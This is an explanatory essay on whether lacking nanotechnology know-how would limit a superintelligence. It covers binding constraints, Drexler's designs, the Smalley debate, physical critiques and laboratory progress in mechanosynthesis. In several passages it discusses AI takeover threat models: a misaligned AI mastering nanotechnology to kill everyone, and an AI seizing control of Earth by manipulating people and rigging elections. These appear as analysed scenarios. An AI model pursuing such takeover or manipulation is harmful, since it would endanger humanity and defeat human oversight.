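# Would knowing how to build nanotechnology be the main limit on what a superintelligence could do?

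## What the question means and how to test it

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which molecule-sized machines would build products by positioning reactive molecules exactly. *Nanotechnology*, a short reference article from Ward's World, describes the goal as programmable nanoscale mechanical systems that could produce atomically precise structures of any complexity.

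People who write about the future of AI often link superintelligence with nanotechnology. They reason that an AI that good at science would soon work out how to build molecular machines, and could use them to remake the world or destroy it. By 2013 the link was familiar enough for a materials scientist to complain about it in *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), a post on the forum LessWrong. Critics answer that intelligence does not replace experiments, machinery, raw materials or the consent of other people. Some add that ignorance of nanotechnology does not explain the current state of the world.

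### Impact and utopia

The question involves two claims. The first, the impact claim, is that a superintelligence could quickly acquire know-how at the level of nanotechnology and would therefore have an enormous effect on the world, good or bad. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has made one of the boldest versions of this claim. She predicts that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, within a year or two of starting to invent things on its own. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes her prediction and separates how capable the AIs become from how hard the technology is. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone works on the difficulty of the technology.

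The utopia claim is that people today lack utopia only because they don't know how to build nanotechnology. Utopia here means a world without the large avoidable harms of present life, where people can live as they wish. Anissimov and Mijic come close to this claim in *Building the everything machine* when they suggest that nanotechnology could help humanity make whatever it needs, atom by atom. But saying that nanotechnology could help is much weaker than saying that knowing how to build it is the one thing missing. Only the stronger claim conflicts with critics such as Francis Fukuyama, who denies in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025) that a shortage of intelligence is the binding constraint on economic growth.

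Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a superintelligence with hostile goals masters molecular manufacturing in a year and uses it to kill everyone. The impact claim would be right, but there would be no utopia. Or suppose cheap, atomically precise manufacturing would end poverty and most disease, but learning to do it takes forty years of experiments that more thinking can't speed up. Then know-how is the missing piece, but a superintelligence can't supply it quickly. An argument against one claim may therefore not apply to the other. For example, evidence that corrupt officials keep cities poor has very little bearing on what a hostile AI could do with a working nanofactory.

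Whether a superintelligence would be hostile is a separate question. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title. A Lawfare discussion of the book that year named three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is (getting an AI to have the goals people want it to have), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Nanotechnology is relevant mainly to the second question and not at all to the first.

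### The remaining terms

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want. An unaligned AI is slightly different, in that nobody has succeeded in giving it human goals. It might pursue something unrelated to people and harm them only because they are in the way.

Some of the best-known estimates concern a system that falls short of superintelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work by itself for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment through a computer, and it runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He kept the same definition in his later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

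Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion far more intelligent AIs should be able to as well. If they couldn't, the smarter AIs still might, and the remaining question would be what their extra intelligence would have to contribute.

Know-how is enough knowledge to make something work, and it comes in layers. Theory shows that a thing is possible and roughly why. A working design gives the parts, dimensions and materials of something that would function if someone built it. Practical skill is what a technician learns by doing the work, such as how to keep a surface clean enough, or which step tends to fail and what to do about it. Having the machines is separate from know-how, although people often confuse the two. An engineer may know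 exactly how to make microchips but have no chip factory.

Rocketry shows how long it can take to get from a correct theory to a working machine. In 1903, as Epoch AI recounts, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would shoot out of a rocket fast enough for it to escape Earth's gravity, whereas gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. So the claim that a superintelligence would know how to build nanotechnology can mean anything from having a correct theory, as Tsiolkovsky did, to having the practical skill of a launch crew, and the time still needed to build it is very different in each case.

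### What it means for a constraint to bind

Both claims depend on whether know-how is what limits an outcome, and economists have a precise way of asking this. Suppose someone chooses a plan x to make an outcome f(x) as large as possible, using at most b₁ of one resource, b₂ of another, and so on. Let V(b₁, b₂, …) be the best outcome these limits allow. A limit is a binding constraint if loosening it alone raises V. Its shadow price, λᵢ = ∂V/∂bᵢ, is the amount V rises per unit of loosening. The online notes *Lagrangian, Shadow Price, and KKT* explain it as the price an optimiser would pay for one more unit of the scarce resource, though it is not an actual listed price.

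If the best plan leaves some of a resource unused, that limit is slack and its shadow price is zero. Lecture notes such as *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* call this rule complementary slackness. *Shadow Values and Complementary Slackness* illustrates it with an economy that uses labour and capital. When labour is the only binding limit, extra capital is worth nothing, and at a different mix of products the reverse is true.

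Textbooks often use a simpler definition. The university course *Linear programming* (2019) defines a binding constraint as one that the best plan meets exactly. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when two inputs tie for scarcest and neither can replace the other. Someone with four left shoes and four right shoes uses them all to make four pairs, yet one more left shoe produces no extra pair. Both supplies bind by the textbook definition, but neither does by the shadow-price test, because only an increase in both helps. Nanotechnology could be in this position if people lack both a workable design and the tools to build it.

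### A small example

A hypothetical project needs know-how, permission and machines, and none of these can replace another. Know-how could support 2 units of output if the other two inputs were unlimited, permission could support 3, and machines could support 5. Output is therefore min(2, 3, 5) = 2, and know-how is the limit. Raising know-how to 10 increases output only to 3, because permission then becomes the limit. The last seven of the eight added units of know-how have no effect.

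Know-how can therefore be the main limit even if having plenty of it would not change everything. Amodei makes a similar point about an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale.

Inputs can often partly replace one another. Better know-how might get more out of old machines, or lead to a method that needs fewer permits. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks and combines them using a single parameter, θ, that sets how severe the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1, the result is the ordinary average, and inputs replace one another freely. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest input. Applying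 this formula to the three inputs above, with permission still at 3 and machines at 5, gives the following outputs for four values of θ.

| How the inputs combine | Know-how at 2 | Know-how at 10 | Know-how unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (θ = 1) | 3.3 | 6.0 | no ceiling |
| Geometric mean (θ = 0) | 3.1 | 5.3 | no ceiling |
| Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | 2.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Minimum (θ = −∞) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

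When θ is below zero, adding know-how alone cannot raise output past a ceiling. Jones assumes that research works this way. In his model, if machines account for a fifth of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.2%. The gain shrinks as the machines improve, unless they also take over more of the tasks. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* reaches a similar result for the wider economy, where the returns to intelligence alone level off because intelligence and physical capability depend on each other. In both models, the levelling-off follows from assuming that the inputs are complements. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not determine how high the ceiling is, and a ceiling at a thousand times present output would do little to ease worries about the impact claim.

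Whether know-how is the binding constraint depends on the actor, the goal and the date. In the earlier case where no input can replace another, an actor that ignores permission has an output of min(2, 5) = 2 at first and min(10, 5) = 5 with the extra know-how. It gains three units of output, while the law-abiding project gained one from the same knowledge. The goal matters because know-how alone is enough for the law-abiding project to do a job that requires an output of 3, but a job that requires 4 also takes more permission. As for the date, Amodei expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first. He then expects intelligence to find ways around many of them, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, but not around the laws of physics.

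### The order of the checks

For claims of this kind Epoch AI recommends defining one technology concretely, stating some assumptions about the AIs (how many there are, how fast they run, what physical equipment they control), and then estimating how long they would take or what resources they would need. Testing the utopia claim as well takes a few more steps. A sensible order is:

1. What exactly is molecular nanotechnology, and does physics allow it? The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) took up a version of this question when it examined the technical feasibility of manufacturing materials and devices at the molecular scale.
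2. How far have laboratories got?
3. How much of the remaining work could an AI do by thought and simulation?
4. How long would the remaining experiments and construction take, given that some experiments have to wait for the results of others?
5. Would a misaligned AI need nanotechnology at all?
6. Is missing know-how what keeps today's world from being a utopia?
7. What would nanotechnology change under different goals and institutions?

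An AI could get nanotechnology soon only if physics permits it and the work that thinking can't replace goes quickly. If either condition clearly fails, the AI can't soon have an enormous impact through nanotechnology, but it might still have one by other means. The question about other means therefore comes before any question about utopia.

### Common errors

An engineer can show that a machine is physically possible without knowing when anyone will build it. Epoch AI makes this distinction when it defends exploratory engineering, the practice of working out detailed pathways to technologies that nobody can build yet. Exploratory engineering has to show that a plausible path exists given enough resources, which is easier than predicting when someone will complete it. By Epoch AI's account, Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with his plan to relay radio and television around the world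 through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. Epoch AI concedes that it picked its examples to make the point and that the full record might look much worse. A superintelligence might greatly shorten a delay like the one Clarke's plan faced, but someone would have to estimate by how much, even if the original idea was sound.

Critics sometimes dismiss the whole worry after refuting one design, even though a different design might work. The blogger titotal, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), mentions the critic Émile Torres, who cites "diamondoid bacteria" (hypothetical microscopic machines made of diamond-like material) as a reason to dismiss AI risk. *For FAI*, a post by a materials scientist, is more careful. The scientist strongly doubts that a lack of cleverness is all that stops people from making a nanoassembler out of a few bottles of chemicals, but is convinced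 that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people and rigging elections. One reply treats nanotechnology as just one of a dozen powerful technologies that an AI might develop, and concludes that at least one of them would probably work. That argument holds only if the technologies can fail independently, which they can't if slow experiments hold back all of them.

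A limit on people may also not apply to every AI. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity (some systems are too chaotic to predict), constraints from humans, and physical laws. All but the constraints from humans apply to any AI. Cells in a dish, for example, grow at the same rate whether the AI is friendly or hostile. Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, may hold back only an AI that respects them, and Amodei notes that an unaligned AI brings the discussion back to risk. Such an AI might still depend on people for a time, for example for electricity or laboratory work. The slowness of ordinary governments doesn't show how long that dependence would last or whether people could use it to stop the AI, so those questions need a separate argument.

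## What molecular nanotechnology would be and whether physics allows it

### Drexler's proposal

Most ideas about molecular nanotechnology go back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He described a route to it in a short paper in 1981, popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). His designs and his standard of proof changed over that time, which is one reason supporters and critics often fail to address each other's arguments.

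The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that machines could build smaller machines, which would build smaller ones still, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting at the bottom instead, because living cells already contain machinery of that size. His route had four steps:

1. Design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and get bacteria to make them.
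2. Let the proteins assemble themselves into machines. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, has more than 50 proteins of its own, and they can come together unaided in a test tube.
3. Use these machines to hold reactive molecules against chosen spots on a workpiece. In ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random in a liquid, and chemists need complex strategies to change one particular bond in a large molecule. Here the position of the tool would select the bond. This is mechanosynthesis, the making or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically bringing a molecule to a chosen site.
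4. Use mechanosynthesis to build a second generation of machines out of compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions. Unlike proteins, these could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to block the first step. Drexler replied that engineers need to understand only enough proteins to build with, not all of them. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

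Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*, opens by noting that coal and diamonds differ in how their atoms are arranged. The book gave the name "assembler" to a molecular machine that builds things by mechanosynthesis, and it imagined assemblers that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's estimate of how long copying would take. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer, for a total of less than 150 million, and then assumed a billion to be safe. A machine that places a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the machine were made of carbon and every copy also copied itself, 56 doublings would produce more than a kilogram of machines in less than 16 hours, provided energy, raw materials and cooling kept up.

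Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that *Nanosystems* covers fewer materials and applications than the earlier book and argues for them more conservatively (*A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*). Most of the designs in *Nanosystems* use "diamondoid" materials, stiff solids with a dense network of strong bonds, as in diamond. Its main production system is a nanofactory, a box of fixed machinery that would sit on a desk. Small organic molecules enter in solution. Sorting devices pick out the right ones and orient them, and conveyor-like mills press them together into tiny parts. Larger mills and then robotic arms join those parts into bigger ones. In Freitas and Merkle's description, ten such stages would make a product weighing about 1 kg and measuring 20 cm across in about an hour.

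The factory needs a huge number of devices working at once. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Chris Phoenix points out that a single device placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make one gram. At that rate, making a kilogram of carbon product in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Drexler's manipulator arm has only about 4 million atoms, so that many arms would weigh less than half a gram. The hard part would be making them all, and for that Drexler relies on factories that build more factories.

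Open Philanthropy lists the main capabilities that *Nanosystems* claims. The error rates below come from Freitas and Merkle.

| Capability | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|
| Precision in positioning reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Speed of mechanosynthesis | over 1 million operations per device per second |
| Time to assemble a 1 kg object | under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) |
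| Time to double the stock of production equipment | under 10,000 seconds |
| Errors in a mature system | 1 in 10¹⁵ operations |
| Errors that a minimal assembler could tolerate | 1 in 10⁸ operations |
| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt |

The speeds come from the small size of the parts. A part a million times smaller has a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it can repeat its motion a million times as often. In the 2015 interview, Drexler imagined molecules one nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, which would deliver 100 million molecules a second to a reaction site.

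Drexler's minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms. If each operation adds one atom and goes wrong once in 10⁸ times, about four copies in five will be perfect. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so even an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ would leave about 50 million out of place. Large products would therefore need spare parts and designs that tolerate faults. Drexler accepted this in 1981, and noted that some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10¹¹ units because they check the copy for errors.

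### Exploratory engineering

Nobody can build this machinery yet, so Drexler uses exploratory engineering to argue for it. He explains in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) that this method resembles the early conceptual phase of ordinary design but has a different purpose. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010) describes its result as an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than a product. Like Epoch AI, Drexler takes rocketry as a precedent.

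The method aims for a lower bound. An exploratory engineer picks the design that is easiest to analyse, which is seldom the best one, and leaves wide margins for error. For example, *Nanosystems* describes computers that work by sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronic circuits on the same scale. Four years later, in a less conservative analysis, Drexler and Ralph Merkle estimated that a different design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation.

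Margins protect against wrong quantities, but not against missing steps. If friction in a bearing turns out to be ten times what Drexler calculated, the factory runs slower or hotter. But if no reaction can add a carbon atom at a corner where the design needs one, the part can't be made, however large the margins on everything else. Most of the serious criticism of *Nanosystems* concerns possible missing steps.

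### Three different targets

Arguments about superintelligence and nanotechnology tend to treat three kinds of technology as one.

Engineered proteins and cells are the most familiar kind of molecular machinery. They work in water, rely largely on random motion to bring molecules together, and have soft parts. They don't strictly count as molecular nanotechnology, because little in them positions reactive molecules exactly, but they can do many of the same jobs.

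Hybrids use biological machinery to make or control something sturdier. Bone and wood are natural examples, because cells use proteins to produce materials that aren't protein. The National Research Council gave some artificial examples in its 2006 review, including chains of modified amino acids that hold a rigid shape and a protein motor that engineers had redesigned so that zinc switches it off. Drexler's proposal for an early machine is also a hybrid. It is a molecular "3D printer" that would work in solution and move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover a reactive site on the surface, and a building block drifting in the liquid would then bind there, so the head wouldn't carry any molecules itself.

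Diamondoid machinery is the dry, stiff kind in *Nanosystems*. Only this kind comes with the figures in the table.

Drexler sees molecular machines as lying on a gradient from soft to hard. Soft machines are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, since chemists can already synthesise chains that fold into shape. Hard machines are simple to design, because a stiff part stays in the shape the engineer drew, but nobody can make them yet. He therefore expects engineers to start with soft machines and use each generation to build a harder one.

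### The argument from biology

The best-known recent argument that nanotechnology is dangerous is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 as part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It starts from the fact that molecular factories already exist. Algae are solar-powered, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, which follow coded instructions to make an enormous range of proteins. Inside nerve cells, a protein called kinesin hauls cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second.

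The argument also holds that evolution is a poor designer and has left most possible designs untried. Evolution is slow. Even a mutation that improves reproduction by 3%, which is a large advantage, takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has trouble with changes that are useful only in combination. If a device needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can rarely favor the combination. A manipulator arm that does nothing until it is complete would be very hard to evolve, though an engineer could design it.

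MIRI adds that proteins are weak because weakness helps them evolve. Strong bonds link the units of a protein chain, but the forces that hold the folded chain in shape are mostly weak, at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Because the folds are loose, small mutations can produce slightly different proteins that still work, which gives evolution variants to select from. An engineer doesn't need materials that can evolve and could choose stronger ones.

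The existence proof is sound for engineered proteins and cells, but it shows much less about diamondoid machinery. Drexler had already used the point about evolution in 1981 to answer people who said that organisms would have such machines if they were possible. It is a good answer, since organisms don't have graphite composites or metal wires either. But the fact that evolution couldn't have found something isn't evidence that it is possible. Many enzymes have to change shape to grip a molecule and let it go, so making one stiffer wouldn't necessarily make it better.

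The argument supports hybrids more directly. Cells already use proteins to make hard materials, and biologists have extended what proteins can do, so it would be surprising if bone, wood and shell were the best materials anyone could ever make this way. MIRI goes further and considers it almost certain that genes could, directly or indirectly, produce tiny devices that manipulate individual atoms. This extrapolation is plausible, but no organism manipulates atoms in the general way MIRI has in mind.

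### Freitas's artificial blood cell

A design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas shows what calculations of this sort can establish. In 1998 he worked out an artificial red blood cell, a hollow sphere one micron across that would carry oxygen as compressed gas. By his estimate, a flawless shell of diamond or corundum (crystalline aluminium oxide) would withstand 100,000 atmospheres. He proposed filling it to only 1,000, a hundredfold safety margin. The If Anyone Builds It supplement reports that such cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues as the same volume of natural red cells, and that someone with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. Freitas also considered how the spheres would draw power from blood glucose and whether they would settle out of the blood.

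The calculation is strong evidence that natural red cells carry far less oxygen than physics allows. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact strength of diamond, since a shell a hundred times weaker than Freitas assumed would still hold the gas. But that safety margin applies to a finished, flawless shell. Freitas doesn't show how anyone could grow one around a set of pumps and sensors, and he assumes the body would tolerate the spheres because it tolerates diamond-like coatings on some medical devices. MIRI concedes that his exact design might well fail, but argues that another could still deliver hundreds of times more oxygen. That may be right, but the figure of 236 applies only to Freitas's design, and a different design would need its own calculation.

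### Smalley's fingers

The most famous criticism of Drexler came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, which wouldn't all fit in a space about a nanometre wide (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

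Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), published in Chemical & Engineering News, includes the letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. His machines would position reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He argued that a machine could guide reactions without gripping each atom, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

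Smalley wrote that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and so couldn't make anything that is unstable in water. Biology can't produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. If assemblers worked without water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as random motion in a liquid does in ordinary chemistry. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent, and keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most side reactions. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, for instance by depositing them from a vapour.

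Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want. To produce the intended reaction, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions as they rearrange, and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Drexler had said that if one reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer could choose other conditions or another target. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

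Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs don't use them. Smalley also overstated his claim about water. The National Research Council later noted that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment. How many reactions the machines could perform is a real problem that neither man settled. Drexler's factory doesn't need every known reaction, but it needs enough to make all of its own parts, including the tips that hold the reactive molecules. A small set of reactions would be enough if it covered those parts, but the factory would need another source of tips if it couldn't make them.

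Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works on manipulating single molecules, made the same point in more detail. When a solid ends at a surface, the outermost atoms often shift and bond with one another, so the site where the next piece should go no longer exists. In the comments on *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Moriarty said hydrogen-coated diamond was one of the few surfaces that avoid this problem. He thought Drexler was wise to choose diamond, but expected similar problems with every material anyone proposed.

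Moriarty also asked Drexler about a specific reaction in *Nanosystems*. According to Moriarty's comments on the Soft Machines blog post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Drexler answered that if it failed, another would do. One working set of reactions is enough to show that mechanosynthesis is possible, so Drexler was entitled to switch. But he hadn't yet shown that any complete set works, and the physicist Richard Jones, who writes the blog, noted that each failed candidate takes the idea further from a machine that can build almost anything.

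### Heat and sticky surfaces

Richard Jones is in some ways the most useful critic because he accepts that molecular machines are possible. Cells are full of them. In *Soft Machines* he calls *Nanosystems* a careful book with no obvious fatal errors, and says its proposals don't obviously break any physical law. He questions whether miniature gears, bearings and conveyor belts are a good way to build at that scale. Small objects in a warm place shake constantly because surrounding molecules strike them (Brownian motion). Surface forces that hardly matter to a car engine are strong enough to make tiny parts stick together. Cells use parts that tolerate and even exploit these effects, and Jones suggests that engineers could apply the same principles with synthetic materials.

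The effect of heat on a positioning arm is easy to calculate. If the arm behaves like a spring with stiffness k, its tip wanders around the intended position with a typical error of

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Drexler (2015) gave an example in a talk at a US Department of Energy workshop. With a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.13 nanometres. If the tip has to stray a full nanometre to cause a mistake, that is eight times σ, and the chance is less than one in 10¹⁴.

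The stiffness an arm needs depends strongly on the allowable error. Because σ falls only with the square root of stiffness, an arm that has to stay within 0.1 nanometres with the same reliability must be 100 times stiffer, at about 25 newtons per metre. Drexler admits that, for this reason, his protein-like printer couldn't place small molecules accurately. So heat doesn't rule out mechanosynthesis, but it explains why Drexler wants to end up with diamond-like materials, and why the early soft machines can't simply do the job of the later ones.

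Surface forces are harder to dismiss with one formula. Jones thinks proponents seriously underestimate the trouble these forces will cause, especially for devices that have to work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold vacuum. A nanofactory could at least seal its moving parts inside a clean, dry chamber, as *Nanosystems* assumes. A microscopic machine operating in air, soil or blood would have to take in raw materials through its walls while keeping everything else out. The free-floating replicators in MIRI's most alarming scenarios would need to do this, so the physical case for them is weaker than for a nanofactory.

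Jones also objects that many important components in *Nanosystems* are still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism, and he sees no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that the change could be gradual. Machines in solution could first control a molecule's position and leave Brownian motion to orient it, and later designs could use less and less solvent. According to the interview notes, he hadn't written much about this transition. It deserves more attention, because Drexler's whole route depends on it.

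### The official reviews

A draft of the 2003 law that funded US nanotechnology research called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", the term Drexler then preferred, was feasible. The New Atlantis reported that the final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had asked a senator's staff to remove the original study.

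The National Research Council committee that did the study examined the broader question anyway. It found that simple self-assembly works for materials and modest devices but has no way to correct errors, so the share of good products falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. Complex manufacturing would need a more controlled process. The committee acknowledged that Drexler's arguments for his version of such a process use accepted science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. But it concluded that the speeds, error rates, efficiencies and range of reactions that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It noted that a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

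This review neither endorses nor refutes Drexler's ideas, though people sometimes cite it as doing one or the other. Open Philanthropy observes that the committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't consider them a reliable basis for prediction. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy points out that the Royal Society's report gave the subject only two pages, which seem to address Drexler's looser ideas from 1986. Drexler now says that the technology he defends includes no "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

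Rintamaki (2024) later reached a similar position in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. He judged that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the real machines might be slower or weaker than the book suggests, and that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments. But his review stops at the fifth of the book's sixteen chapters, before the one on mechanosynthesis, which critics have criticized most.

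### What the physics supports for each target

Engineered proteins and cells are certainly possible. An argument about superintelligence can safely assume microscopic, solar-powered machines that copy themselves in less than a day and make complicated proteins to order, because some natural cells already do this. How far anyone could improve on natural cells is less certain.

There is good physical reason to think hybrids could make stronger and more varied materials than organisms make today. Bone and wood are natural precedents, and no known law forbids it. Whether hybrids could go on to build general-purpose machinery is still a conjecture, and Drexler's path to diamondoid relies on the same conjecture.

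No known physical law forbids diamondoid machinery, but nobody has shown a complete set of reactions that would produce it. That is enough to take it seriously as something a superintelligence might build, but not enough to treat a three-hour doubling time as established. Algae aren't evidence for that figure, because they show only what proteins in water can do. Estimates of how fast an AI could act that rely on Drexler's figures should therefore include a probability that the chemistry works at all.

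## How far laboratories have got

Researchers began placing single atoms where they wanted them around 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons leak across the gap. This current drops steeply with distance, so the microscope can use it to trace the shape of the surface. The same tip can push or drag the atoms underneath. The xenon atoms were only resting on the metal, but mechanosynthesis has to make and break strong chemical bonds. In 2003 a team shifted chosen silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone, but adding atoms to build something up proved much harder.

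### The diamond route up to 2023

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, looked into what had become of diamond mechanosynthesis and questioned Philip Moriarty. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle helped start in the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, build complex structures with it and run many tools in parallel by about 2023, and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the project listed was theory or simulation.

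One of those simulations shows how difficult the basic operation is. A tool made of diamond-like cages held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and was meant to leave the pair on a diamond surface. Lowering the tool was easy, because bonding to the surface released about 3 electronvolts (eV) of energy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 eV, and it took less energy to pull the carbon away with the tool than to leave it behind. The germanium tool failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later simulation the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. The researchers also found that two of these tools would ruin each other if they touched.

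Only Moriarty's group at Nottingham tried experiments. After ten months on diamond, they had a few blurry images. On silicon, a researcher can usually repair a damaged microscope tip by pushing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse, which leaves fresh silicon on the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating to about 1,200°C and cooling. The group changed to silicon, where they flipped an atomic-scale switch by pushing on it.

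titotal judged from this that research on the diamond route was close to dead. At the existing pace, nanofactories seemed at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all, and titotal guessed that they wouldn't be diamondoid. Moriarty noted that nobody had used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Some of the work had continued in private. According to a scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Nanofactory Corporation was pursuing it in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought that firm in 2017. The firm became CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle have co-written recent papers from the company. So the scarcity of publications after about 2013 was weaker evidence of a dead end than it looked.

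The new owner also had money. In *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the Government of Canada announced $40 million in public funding for a $220 million project to manufacture with atomic precision on a commercial scale. Henderson (2019) reported in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that the project would last five years. More than six years later, the company published its first results with a new kind of microscope, which were about removing single hydrogen atoms.

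### The inverted microscope

An ordinary tunnelling microscope is a poor chemical tool because researchers seldom know which atoms are at the end of its tip, and those atoms can change whenever the tip touches something. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the roles of tip and surface (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025).

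Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C for five minutes cleans the point and blunts it into a flat terrace tens of nanometres across, whose atoms form a known, regular pattern. Tall molecules are scattered over the opposite surface. Each has three legs, a rigid cage shaped like a fragment of diamond, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. When the pyramid passes over a molecule, that molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace.

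The terrace is the building site, and the molecules serve as both imaging tips and chemical tools. To change tools, the operator moves the pyramid over a different molecule. The method relies on the property of silicon that had attracted Moriarty's group: heat alone restores a clean surface. The team has reheated probes at least a dozen times. They had earlier tried shaping silicon probes inside the microscope, but this could take from a few hours to a month and usually failed.

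The first reaction they demonstrated moved a hydrogen atom from the silicon to the carbon. When the two are far apart, an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the hydrogen on the silicon. Bringing them closer shrinks the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 eV lower. The reaction needs no heat, voltage or current.

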